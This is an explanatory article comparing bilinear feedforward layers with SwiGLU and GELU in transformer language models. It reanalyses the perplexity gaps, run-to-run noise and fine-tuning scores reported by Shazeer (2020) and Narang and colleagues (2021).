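# What bilinear gated linear units cost in perplexity compared with SwiGLU and GELU in transformer language models

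## Bilinear, SwiGLU and GELU layers, and how their cost is measured

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence by passing the sequence through a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feedforward layer (called the MLP in many papers), which then transforms the vector at each position separately. The feedforward layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard model.

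A bilinear layer is a feedforward layer without an activation function, the nonlinear function that most neural network layers apply to each intermediate value. It multiplies two linear projections of its input together and projects the result back. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, want such layers because linear algebra is enough to analyse their weights. Most current language models use SwiGLU, a similar layer that keeps an activation function and predicts text slightly better. The bilinear layer's disadvantage is this difference in prediction quality, which is small enough to be easy to mismeasure.

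### The three layers

The input to the layer is a row vector x of d_model numbers (768 in a small model). The older design has two weight matrices. W turns x into d_ff intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and W₂ turns the hidden units back into d_model numbers. The layer applies an activation function between these two steps. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix and the layer would be linear.

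GELU layer: GELU(xW)W₂, where GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A ReLU layer has the same structure but uses max(0, z), and a squared ReLU layer uses max(0, z)².

A gated linear unit, or GLU, adds a third matrix V of the same shape as W. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions inside transformers, among them these two:

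SwiGLU layer: (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z)

Bilinear layer: (xW ⊙ xV)W₂

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1. The projection xW is the gate. SwiGLU applies Swish to the gate, GEGLU applies GELU, and ReGLU applies ReLU. The general form of Swish is z·sigmoid(βz), where β sets how sharply the gate switches on. Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, note that modern transformers typically fix β at 1, a case also called SiLU. When β = 0, the sigmoid always equals one half, so SwiGLU becomes a bilinear layer multiplied by one half.

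A single hidden unit with a two-dimensional input shows how bilinear and SwiGLU layers differ. Let its column of W be (1, −1) and its column of V be (1, 1). For the input (2, 1), the gate is 2 − 1 = 1 and the other projection is 2 + 1 = 3. The bilinear unit gives 1 × 3 = 3, and the SwiGLU unit gives Swish(1) × 3 = 0.731 × 3 ≈ 2.19. For the input (1, 2), the gate is −1 and the other projection is still 3, so the bilinear unit gives −3 and the SwiGLU unit gives −0.269 × 3 ≈ −0.81. The SwiGLU value is the bilinear value times the sigmoid of the gate, which is about 0.73 when the gate is 1 and 0.27 when it is −1.

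SwiGLU is the usual choice in current open models. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted GLU variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter-scale model that also uses SwiGLU, but keeps the ungated factor between −10 and 10 and the gate below 10 to remove outliers and steady the training. Kimi K3 instead uses a relative of SwiGLU called SiTU, whose formula appears in *GC-MoE K3* (2026). SiTU behaves like SwiGLU for small values, but both of its factors level off for large ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 uses squared ReLU without a gate, according to *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026).

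### Why drop the activation

The bilinear unit in the example computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂², an expression that comes directly from the weights and holds for every input. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that the same is true of a whole layer. If x is written as a column, and w and v are one unit's columns of W and V, the unit's value is (wᵀx)(vᵀx) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. W₂ only adds such terms with fixed coefficients, so each output of the layer has the form xᵀBx, where B is a d_model × d_model matrix that we can calculate without running the model. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives a three-dimensional array, which is the third-order tensor in Sharkey's note.

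Each entry of B is the layer's weight on a pair of input coordinates. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) goes further and analyzes B through its eigenvectors. Only the symmetric part of B affects the output, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero. A symmetric matrix can be split into perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output is a sum of terms λ(uᵀx)², one for each eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few input directions account for most of the output. In the toy unit, the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

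None of this works exactly for SwiGLU. Its unit multiplies x₁² − x₂² by sigmoid(x₁ − x₂), a factor that changes with each input, so no fixed matrix B describes it. GELU and ReLU layers have the same problem. Sharkey argues that we can only learn which units an input will activate by running the layer on it, which assumes the computation we wanted to explain.

Sharkey relied on Shazeer's result that bilinear layers perform at least as well as GELU and ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. He added that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet determined whether this held in larger models.

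### Matching the number of weights

A GLU has three weight matrices and a GELU layer has two, so the GLU has more parameters at the same hidden width. Shazeer offset this by cutting the GLU's hidden width to two thirds of the GELU layer's, which is now standard. With d_model = 768, the parameter counts are as follows.

| Layer | Matrices | Hidden width | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 2 | 3,072 | 4,718,592 |
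| SwiGLU or bilinear, matched | 3 | 2,048 | 4,718,592 |
| SwiGLU or bilinear, unmatched | 3 | 3,072 | 7,077,888 |

The unmatched layer has 50% more weights. The attention layer in the same block usually has four matrices of 768 × 768, another 2,359,296 weights, so the whole block grows by a third. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the same figure, 33%, for putting a bilinear layer into an otherwise unchanged model. It suggests a hidden width of three times d_model as a compromise, which still makes the model 8% larger.

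Larger models predict better, so unless the models compared are the same size, gains from size can be mistaken for gains from the gate. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that in their models the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, falls as training compute to the power −0.054. If that rate applied here, a third more compute would lower the loss by roughly 1.5%, regardless of the layer's design. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.045 nats (the unit of loss), several times the differences between bilinear layers and SwiGLU.

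This problem affects comparisons with GELU and ReLU layers. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers both have three weight matrices, so layers of equal width have the same number of weights.

Matching is also less exact in practice. The usual GELU width is 4 × d_model, so the matched GLU width is 8/3 × d_model, which graphics processors often handle inefficiently. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) treats 8/3 as only a suggestion and cites a 70-billion-parameter model whose feedforward layers are significantly larger than that ratio would give.

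### Loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.386 nats and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens.

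Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a difference in loss becomes a ratio of perplexities. Shazeer found a gap of 0.012 nats between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in his long runs. Since e^0.012 ≈ 1.012, a gap of that size makes the worse model's perplexity about 1.2% higher at any starting loss. For example, losses of 3.000 and 3.012 give perplexities of 20.09 and 20.33.

Some papers instead report the difference as a percentage of the loss. One per cent of a loss of 1.5 is 0.015 nats, or about 1.5% in perplexity, while one per cent of a loss of 3 is 0.03 nats, or about 3%. Absolute losses also depend on the test text and the tokenizer, so only differences within a single experiment are very informative. A lower perplexity also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) cites several studies in which perplexity did not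 reliably predict accuracy on practical tasks when the architectures differed.

### Four ways to state a cost

Most comparisons train both architectures for the same number of steps on the same data and subtract the losses. For bilinear layers, this gives the gap to SwiGLU (bilinear loss minus SwiGLU loss) and the lead over GELU (GELU loss minus bilinear loss). These differences are easy to compute, but few people have a sense of how much a hundredth of a nat matters, which makes them hard to interpret.

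A more tangible measure is the extra training data, or extra steps, that the worse architecture needs to reach the better one's loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small gap in loss can mean a lot of data. Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in six models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the largest, SwiGLU's training loss was 1% lower, and they estimate that a difference of this size could speed up pretraining by 20–25%. With their exponent, loss falls as compute to the power −0.054, so a 1% improvement takes about 1.2 times the compute, which makes their estimate plausible.

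A developer who pays for hardware by the hour may care more about the loss after equal wall-clock time. That loss depends on the machine and the code as well as the architecture. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found SwiGLU up to 5% slower than squared ReLU, so they put its net advantage at 15–20%. A badly chosen hidden width can add more time than the layer itself. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the study that led to the BLOOM model, reports that the team chose GELU over SwiGLU because SwiGLU ran slower. The team later traced most of the slowdown to a hidden width of 5,456, which fitted the processor badly, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

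The last option is to compare losses at an equal number of additions and multiplications. A matched bilinear or SwiGLU layer of the size above needs about 9.4 million of these operations per token on a forward pass, two for each weight. SwiGLU's 2,048 sigmoids add almost nothing to that, so comparing these two layers at equal arithmetic is practically the same as comparing them at equal steps.

Layers that do the same amount of arithmetic can still run at different speeds, so *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) treats parameter count, arithmetic and speed as separate measures of efficiency. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) found that in small and medium-sized models, combining SwiGLU's two projections and moving the intermediate values in and out of memory can take up to 37% of the feedforward layer's time. A bilinear layer also multiplies two projections, so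 it has to do most of the same work, and dropping the sigmoid probably saves only a small part of that 37%.

### Noise between runs

Two runs of the same architecture end at different losses because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) lists a third source of noise, the limited sample of text used to measure the loss.

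In small models, this noise is about as large as the differences being measured. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens. Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, produced nearly as much spread. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that two runs of a 124-million-parameter model that differ only in a seed typically differ in training loss by more than 0.01 nats.

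If each run's result has a standard deviation of 0.0082, the difference between one bilinear run and one SwiGLU run has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0082, or about 0.0116. Even if the two architectures were equally good, their results would differ by 0.01 or more in either direction nearly 40% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.005, half of a 0.01 gap, would take about six runs of each.

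Noise can be much lower in larger runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens and found standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the batch size. Three runs are few for estimating a spread, but if noise is that low, even a single pair of runs would be fair evidence of a 0.01 gap. An experimenter with one run per architecture can't tell whether the noise is that low, so *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* recommends measuring a noise floor with several seeds.

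Running more seeds does not correct for unequal tuning. Ajroldi and colleagues warn that the effects of a badly chosen learning rate or batch size can be mistaken for a property of the architecture. If an experimenter tunes the learning rate on SwiGLU and reuses it for the bilinear layer, the comparison may favor SwiGLU.

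## Shazeer's 2020 comparison in T5

Bilinear layers appeared in language models before the transformer. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the gated linear unit in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, using a network without attention. Each layer computed two convolutions of its input, each combining the vectors of a few neighboring words in a fixed window. It then passed one through a sigmoid and multiplied the result by the other.

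Three versions of the model were trained on Google Billion Word, a corpus of almost a billion words of shuffled English sentences, to see what the sigmoid contributed. The linear version had no gate and reached a perplexity of 115. The bilinear version kept the multiplication but not the sigmoid, and reached 61. The full sigmoid version was about 20 points lower, at roughly 41. For comparison, a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short word sequences, scored 67.6.

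Adding the multiplication improved log-perplexity by about 0.63 nats, and adding the sigmoid improved it by about another 0.40. The sigmoid's gain is more than thirty times the gap Shazeer later found between bilinear layers and SwiGLU, but it is a rough figure because Dauphin and colleagues give the sigmoid's advantage as a round number. They matched parameter counts and trained each model for 100 hours when they compared activation functions on this corpus, but they don't say whether they did either for the bilinear run.

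Dauphin et al. credit the bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton's *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (2007), and Shazeer repeats the credit, but the connection is loose. Mnih and Hinton predicted the next word's feature vector as a linear function of the preceding words' vectors, then scored each candidate word by the dot product of its vector with the prediction. That score is bilinear because it is linear in the context for a fixed candidate and linear in the candidate for a fixed context. A bilinear layer's output, by contrast, is quadratic in a single input. If anything, Mnih and Hinton's model is closer to Dauphin et al.'s linear network, which had a perplexity of 115.

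### The training setup

Shazeer tried these layers in T5, a Google transformer from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 has an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that generates the output. Shazeer used the base size, which has 12 layers each in the encoder and decoder, a d_model of 768 and about 220 million parameters in total.

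Shazeer trained eight T5 variants that differed only in their feedforward layers. The three ungated layers (ReLU, GELU and Swish) had a hidden width of 3,072, while the five gated layers had a width of 2,048 so that all eight variants had the same number of weights and used the same amount of computation.

The training task was to fill in missing pieces of text. The T5 team's procedure removes 15% of the tokens and puts a placeholder in place of each missing piece. For example, it might cut "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The decoder then has to write the missing pieces, with a placeholder before each one. *Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer, Lan and colleagues, 2020), a study of attention layers with the same setup, gives the average length of a piece as three tokens.

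Each example had 512 input tokens and 114 output tokens, and the loss covers only the output. With 15% of tokens removed in spans of three, about 28 of the 114 output tokens are placeholders. These always appear in the same order, so the model only has to predict when the next one comes, which is probably easier than predicting ordinary words. This is one reason not to compare Shazeer's losses with those of models that predict the next token.

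A full run took 524,288 steps of 128 examples each, or about 34 billion input tokens from C4, a corpus of web text. This was only part of C4, so no text was repeated. Shazeer used the Adafactor optimizer with a learning rate that fell as one over the square root of the step number, then linearly over the last tenth of training. Unlike the T5 team, he did not use dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, because results were better without it. He measured the loss on a part of C4 held out from training.

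Shazeer trained each variant once at full length and four times for 65,536 steps to measure noise. At his figure of about 0.15 seconds per step, a full run took around 22 hours on a cluster of 32 TPU cores (Google's AI processors). A second full run of each of the bilinear and SwiGLU models would have taken less than two days in total and given some indication of the noise at full length, which the short runs can't provide.

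### The losses

The table gives Shazeer's losses in nats, with the standard deviation over the four short runs in brackets. The last column shows the final loss as perplexity.

| Feedforward layer | Loss at 65,536 steps | Loss at 524,288 steps | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 | 5.35 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 | 5.36 |
| Swish, ungated | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 | 5.38 |
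| Sigmoid GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 | 5.28 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 | 5.20 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 | 5.18 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 | 5.13 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 | 5.12 |

The bilinear layer's log-perplexity is 0.016 nats higher than SwiGLU's after the short runs and 0.012 nats higher after the full runs, so its perplexity is 1.6% and 1.2% higher. Its log-perplexity is 0.023 nats lower than GELU's after the short runs and 0.031 nats lower after the full runs, so its perplexity is 2.3% and 3.1% lower.

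The gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU narrowed by only 0.004 as training went on, which is well within the noise. Over the same period, the bilinear layers' lead over ReLU shrank from 0.037 to 0.029. These results don't show that bilinear layers improve relative to the others with more training.

In the table, removing SwiGLU's activation leaves a bilinear layer and raises log-perplexity by 0.012 nats. Removing the multiplication instead, and using the saved weights to widen the layer, leaves the ungated Swish layer and raises log-perplexity by 0.047 nats, about four times as much. Most of SwiGLU's advantage over the older layers therefore comes from multiplying two projections, which a bilinear layer also does. At the end of training, the bilinear model's improvement over GELU was 72% of SwiGLU's.

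### Is the gap larger than the noise?

In the short runs, the bilinear layer's lead over GELU is about 6.5 times its standard error, so there is little doubt that it is real. The gap to SwiGLU is less certain, partly because SwiGLU's four runs varied more than those of any other layer. The gap's standard error is about 0.0056 nats, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.001 to 0.031 nats. GEGLU gives a cleaner comparison because its runs varied less and GELU has a similar shape to Swish. The bilinear layer trails GEGLU by 0.018 nats, which is between five and six standard errors.

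The final losses come from single runs. If full runs vary about as much as the short ones, whose typical standard deviation is 0.0055, two equally good layers would differ by 0.012 or more about one time in eight. The bilinear layer's final gap of 0.012 to SwiGLU would then be weak evidence by itself, but its lead over GELU would still be about four standard deviations of the difference between two runs.

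*Talking-Heads Attention* offers a rough check on these figures because its baseline is nominally the same model as Shazeer's ReLU baseline. It reports a loss of 1.678 for that model after a full run, against 1.677 in the GLU comparison. This suggests that full runs may be quite repeatable, although one pair of runs can't establish that. The short runs agree less well, averaging 1.982 there and 1.997 in the GLU comparison, a difference of about five standard errors. Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain this, so something else in the setup had probably changed. If all the runs in the GLU comparison shared one setup, the change doesn't affect the gaps within it, but the discrepancy is almost as large as the gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU in the short runs.

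The evidence suggests that the bilinear layer is worse than the best gated layers by about 0.01 to 0.02 nats. It trails SwiGLU, GEGLU and ReGLU at both training lengths, but its gap to ReGLU at the end of training is only 0.003 nats, which could easily be chance.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Shazeer then trained each finished model further on a mixture of tasks from GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD to see whether the differences in loss carried over. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. SQuAD consists of questions about passages, and its exact-match score is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

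| Feedforward layer | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 83.86 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| Swish, ungated | 83.60 | 72.40 | 83.25 |
| Sigmoid GLU | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.235 | 0.416 | 0.343 |

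The bilinear model has the best exact-match score on SQuAD and the lowest GLUE average of the five gated models. Shazeer took the standard deviations from the T5 team, who trained their baseline ten times from scratch. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between two runs, the bilinear model is 1.7 behind SwiGLU on GLUE, 1.3 behind on SuperGLUE and 0.8 ahead on SQuAD, and these gaps are too small to be convincing.

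The bilinear model's 0.88-point deficit to ReGLU on GLUE is harder to dismiss because it is about 2.6 standard deviations. However, it is the largest gap in four such comparisons, and much of it probably comes from one task, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. ReGLU scored 56.16 on CoLA and the bilinear model 51.02, but repeated runs of the T5 baseline varied by more than a point on that task. On MNLI, one of the sentence-implication tasks, the bilinear model had the best score of all eight models.

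The true noise may also be larger than those standard deviations. The T5 team used dropout in pretraining and fine-tuned on the benchmarks separately, while Shazeer fine-tuned each model once on all of them together. He also reported the best checkpoint for each task, chosen on the same data he used for scoring. The repeated ReLU baseline in *Talking-Heads Attention* scored 84.36 on GLUE, the same as SwiGLU, against 83.80 in the GLU comparison. Repeating a nominally identical experiment therefore changed the GLUE average by as much as the difference between bilinear and SwiGLU.

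The only clear pattern is that all five gated models, including the bilinear one, beat all three ungated ones on SuperGLUE. The scores are too noisy to rank the bilinear model against the other gated models.

### Why did bilinear beat the sigmoid GLU?

Dauphin and colleagues found that the sigmoid GLU performed much better than the bilinear layer. In T5, however, the bilinear model beat the sigmoid GLU by 0.022 nats in the short runs, more than five standard errors, and by 0.015 nats at the end of training. Adding an activation function to the gate therefore doesn't always help. The sigmoid made the model worse, while ReLU, GELU and Swish improved it or left it about the same.

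Part of the reversal may come from the surrounding network. In the convolutional model, the gate supplied the only nonlinearity before the final softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A transformer also has nonlinear steps in its attention layers, and it normalizes the size of the vectors that enter each layer. This normalization should matter especially for bilinear layers, because doubling the input to a bilinear layer quadruples its output. Without it, large values can grow very quickly in a deep stack. A sigmoid gate prevents this growth because it never exceeds 1. This protection probably matters less in T5, although neither paper tested the explanation.

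The sigmoid also has the disadvantage of making the unit nearly linear over part of its range. The sigmoid is close to 1 when the gate's input is large and positive, and close to one half when that input is near zero. In both cases the unit roughly multiplies its other projection by a constant, as a linear layer would. The bilinear unit always multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, and SwiGLU, GEGLU and ReGLU do nearly the same when the gate's input is large and positive. All four had lower perplexity than the sigmoid GLU at both training lengths.

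Shazeer offered no explanation for his results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, argues that the multiplication in gated layers explains them. An ungated ReLU layer builds its output from straight pieces, while a ReGLU layer uses quadratic pieces, which follow a smooth curve more closely. In theory, doubling the parameters cuts the error to a quarter for the ungated layer and to an eighth for the gated one. Small networks fitted to a one-dimensional curve came close to both rates.

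This fits the poor performance of the sigmoid, whose gate levels off and so loses the quadratic growth. But the argument doesn't directly apply to bilinear layers. With a one-dimensional input, a bilinear layer of any width computes a single quadratic, because a sum of quadratics is also quadratic. The extra pieces in Queiruga's theory come from the ReLU. Queiruga also cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, and found no difference between the two layers on a dataset of California house prices.

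Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain differently why gates help in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They analyze simplified two-layer networks and show that a gate makes the training problem better conditioned, so gradient descent progresses more evenly across directions and converges faster. In their experiments, gated and ungated models with equal training loss did about equally well on new data, so the benefit was faster training. Their theory compares a ReLU layer with and without a gate, but it doesn't predict whether a gate would work better with a sigmoid or with no activation.

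Unlike the bilinear gate, the sigmoid gate has an upper limit and never becomes negative. Shazeer's experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), research on gates had still not isolated whether SwiGLU needs a gate without an upper limit.

### Limits of the experiment

Shazeer tested only one model size, 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards, although Pearce and colleagues cite his result as evidence from large models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports results for several of the variants, retrained at about the same size. Training was also short. The T5 team noted in 2019 that RoBERTa, an earlier language model, had used 2.2 trillion tokens, more than sixty times as many. Because Shazeer compared the models after the same number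 of training steps, his table doesn't directly show how much extra data a bilinear model would need to match SwiGLU.

T5's training task also differs from that of current language models. Its encoder sees the text on both sides of each missing piece, whereas a model such as Llama predicts every token from the preceding text alone. The feedforward variants would probably rank the same in such a model, since the feedforward layer has the same role in both, but the gap is less likely to stay at exactly 0.012 nats.

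The lack of separate tuning could matter more for a gap this small. Shazeer reports one training recipe for all eight variants, taken mostly from the T5 team, whose baseline used ReLU. Near zero, Swish(z) is about z/2, so with the same small initial weights, a bilinear layer initially produces outputs roughly twice as large as SwiGLU's. The best learning rate or initial scale may therefore differ between the two. Tuning each layer separately could make the gap smaller or larger, and a change of 0.005 nats would alter it by about 40%.

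## The 2021 repetition by Narang and colleagues

In 2021 a Google team led by Sharan Narang trained Shazeer's feedforward layers again as part of a much larger comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* To find out why so few proposed changes to the transformer had caught on, the team reimplemented more than 40 of them in one codebase and trained them under shared conditions. Most made no meaningful difference, but SwiGLU and GEGLU improved on the ReLU baseline in every setting without slowing training. The results list the bilinear layer as LiGLU.

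### Two sets of runs

The baseline is essentially the T5 base model that Shazeer used. It and all the feedforward variants have 223 million parameters and use 11.1 trillion operations, probably for one forward pass over a batch. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) used the same codebase in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and reported 11.4 trillion operations for a single forward pass of their own 223-million-parameter model.

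Training again consisted of filling in missing pieces of C4 text, without dropout. Narang and colleagues trained each variant five times for 65,536 steps and once for the full 524,288 steps, with 65,536 tokens per batch. They kept the hyperparameters fixed across the feedforward variants because they wanted to find changes that help without special tuning.

They compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU twice, using a different way of representing word order each time. The main runs used relative attention, which adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. A second set of runs, reported in an appendix, used learned position embeddings, which give each position its own trained vector.

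The captions of the results tables label the values as perplexities, but the values must be log-perplexities, as the text defines them. A perplexity of 1.8 would be implausibly low, equivalent to a choice between fewer than two equally likely tokens, while a log-perplexity of 1.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, which is close to Shazeer's results. The table gives the losses in nats, with the standard deviation over the five short runs in brackets.

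| Feedforward layer | Relative attention, 65,536 steps | Relative attention, 524,288 steps | Learned positions, 65,536 steps | Learned positions, 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.182 (0.005) | 1.838 | 2.245 (0.005) | 1.865 |
| GELU | 2.179 (0.003) | 1.838 | 2.220 (0.005) | 1.863 |
| Swish, ungated | 2.186 (0.003) | 1.847 | 2.234 (0.005) | 1.865 |
| Sigmoid GLU | 2.174 (0.003) | 1.814 | 2.212 (0.005) | 1.834 |
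| Bilinear (LiGLU) | 2.149 (0.005) | 1.798 | 2.180 (0.002) | 1.816 |
| ReGLU | 2.145 (0.004) | 1.803 | 2.190 (0.008) | 1.832 |
| SwiGLU | 2.127 (0.003) | 1.789 | 2.168 (0.006) | 1.806 |
| GEGLU | 2.130 (0.006) | 1.792 | 2.172 (0.010) | 1.807 |
| *Bilinear's gap to SwiGLU* | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| *Bilinear's lead over GELU* | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.047 |

At the end of training with relative attention, the bilinear model's perplexity is about 0.9% higher than SwiGLU's and 3.9% lower than GELU's. With learned positions, it is about 1.0% higher than SwiGLU's and 4.6% lower than GELU's. In both settings the bilinear layer achieves about 82% of SwiGLU's improvement over GELU, somewhat more than the 72% in Shazeer's runs.

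The choice of position encoding affects the loss more than the activation does. Switching from relative attention to learned positions raises the final loss by 0.017 nats for SwiGLU and 0.018 for the bilinear layer, nearly twice the increase from removing SwiGLU's activation.

The bilinear layer again beats the sigmoid GLU, by 0.016 and 0.018 nats. It also finishes ahead of ReGLU in both settings, whereas in Shazeer's full runs it was 0.003 nats behind, so ReLU doesn't reliably improve the gate the way Swish and GELU do.

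Narang and colleagues' losses are all higher than Shazeer's, by about 0.15 nats in the full runs with relative attention. Part of the reason may be that Shazeer lowered the learning rate linearly over the last tenth of training, which they don't mention doing. But the final gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU hardly changed, from 0.012 to 0.009, so it doesn't seem to depend much on such details.

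### How repeatable are the full runs?

In the short runs, the bilinear layer trails SwiGLU by about eight standard errors with relative attention and four with learned positions. This is much stronger evidence than Shazeer's four short runs, and it leaves little doubt that SwiGLU is better at this stage of training.

Each final loss again comes from a single run. The short runs of these two layers have a typical standard deviation of 0.004. If full runs vary as much, two equally good layers would differ by 0.009 or more about one time in seven. Ajroldi and colleagues measured a smaller standard deviation across seeds, 0.0027, for a 50-million-parameter model, which would lower the chance to about one in fifty.

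The appendix provides a better check, because it includes a ReLU model with the main baseline's relative attention, which is nominally a second copy of that baseline. The two have final losses of 1.838 and 1.840. The final losses of Shazeer's ReLU baseline and its repetition also differed by just 0.001. Two pairs are too few to measure the noise precisely, and the operation counts of the 2021 pair differ slightly (11.1 and 11.3 trillion), so the code may not have been identical. Still, if full runs usually agree to within a few thousandths of a nat, a gap of about 0.01 that appears in both settings is very unlikely to be chance.

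The copies agree less well after the short runs, where their average losses are 2.182 and 2.194, more than three standard errors apart. Something besides the random seed probably differed, so the early gaps to SwiGLU, 0.022 in one setting and 0.012 in the other, may be less precise than their standard errors suggest. This also makes the apparent narrowing of the gap with relative attention hard to interpret, especially since the gap barely changed with learned positions.

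### Speed

The bilinear model trained at 3.59 steps per second and SwiGLU at 3.53, a difference of 1.7%. With learned positions, the speeds were 3.88 and 3.82, a difference of 1.6%. A small speedup is plausible because the bilinear layer skips a sigmoid, but two copies of the baseline differed by 2% (3.50 and 3.57), so these measurements can't confirm it. If the speedup is real, it shortens a 41-hour run by about 40 minutes.

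That is not enough to make up for the higher loss, so SwiGLU would still be ahead after equal training time. With relative attention, the bilinear model's loss fell by 0.351 nats between the short and full runs, a span of three doublings in the number of steps, or 0.117 nats per doubling. At that rate it would need between 5% and 6% more steps to make up 0.009 nats. The true figure is probably higher, because each doubling usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

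### Scores on practical tasks

Narang and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on SuperGLUE, XSum and WebQuestions. SuperGLUE is the collection of language tasks that Shazeer also used. For XSum, the model summarizes a document, and the ROUGE-2 score measures how many two-word sequences its summary shares with a reference summary. For WebQuestions, the model answers factual questions from memory.

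They also trained each architecture from scratch to translate English into German, using the WMT 2014 dataset. The BLEU score measures how closely the output matches reference translations. In the table, the number before each slash is for relative attention and the number after it is for learned positions. Translation scores are available only for relative attention.

| Feedforward layer | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | WMT translation |
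|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 70.97 / 67.24 | 17.78 / 16.94 | 23.02 / 24.60 | 26.62 |
| GELU | 73.67 / 68.32 | 17.86 / 17.10 | 25.13 / 23.28 | 26.47 |
| Bilinear | 73.97 / 68.45 | 17.97 / 17.55 | 24.34 / 24.60 | 26.53 |
| ReGLU | 73.40 / 67.40 | 18.36 / 17.38 | 24.87 / 21.96 | 27.02 |
| SwiGLU | 74.21 / 68.19 | 18.20 / 17.51 | 24.34 / 25.13 | 27.02 |
| GEGLU | 74.86 / 70.26 | 18.27 / 17.69 | 24.87 / 24.87 | 26.87 |

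The table omits the sigmoid GLU because its three fine-tuning scores appear to contain a copying error. They are identical in both settings, even though the losses differ.

On SuperGLUE, the bilinear model is 0.24 points behind SwiGLU with relative attention and 0.26 ahead with learned positions. Neither difference means much, since the two copies of the ReLU baseline differ by 1.78 points (70.97 and 72.75). On XSum, the bilinear model is 0.23 behind in one setting and 0.04 ahead in the other.

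WebQuestions is even less informative because so few questions decide the score. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) held out 10% of the training questions for validation, and the 2021 study adopted their version of the task. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) gives the size of the training set as 3,778 questions, which leaves about 378 for validation, each worth 0.26 points. The scores are consistent with a validation set of that size. With relative attention, the bilinear and SwiGLU models each answered 92 questions correctly, and with learned positions they answered 93 and 95.

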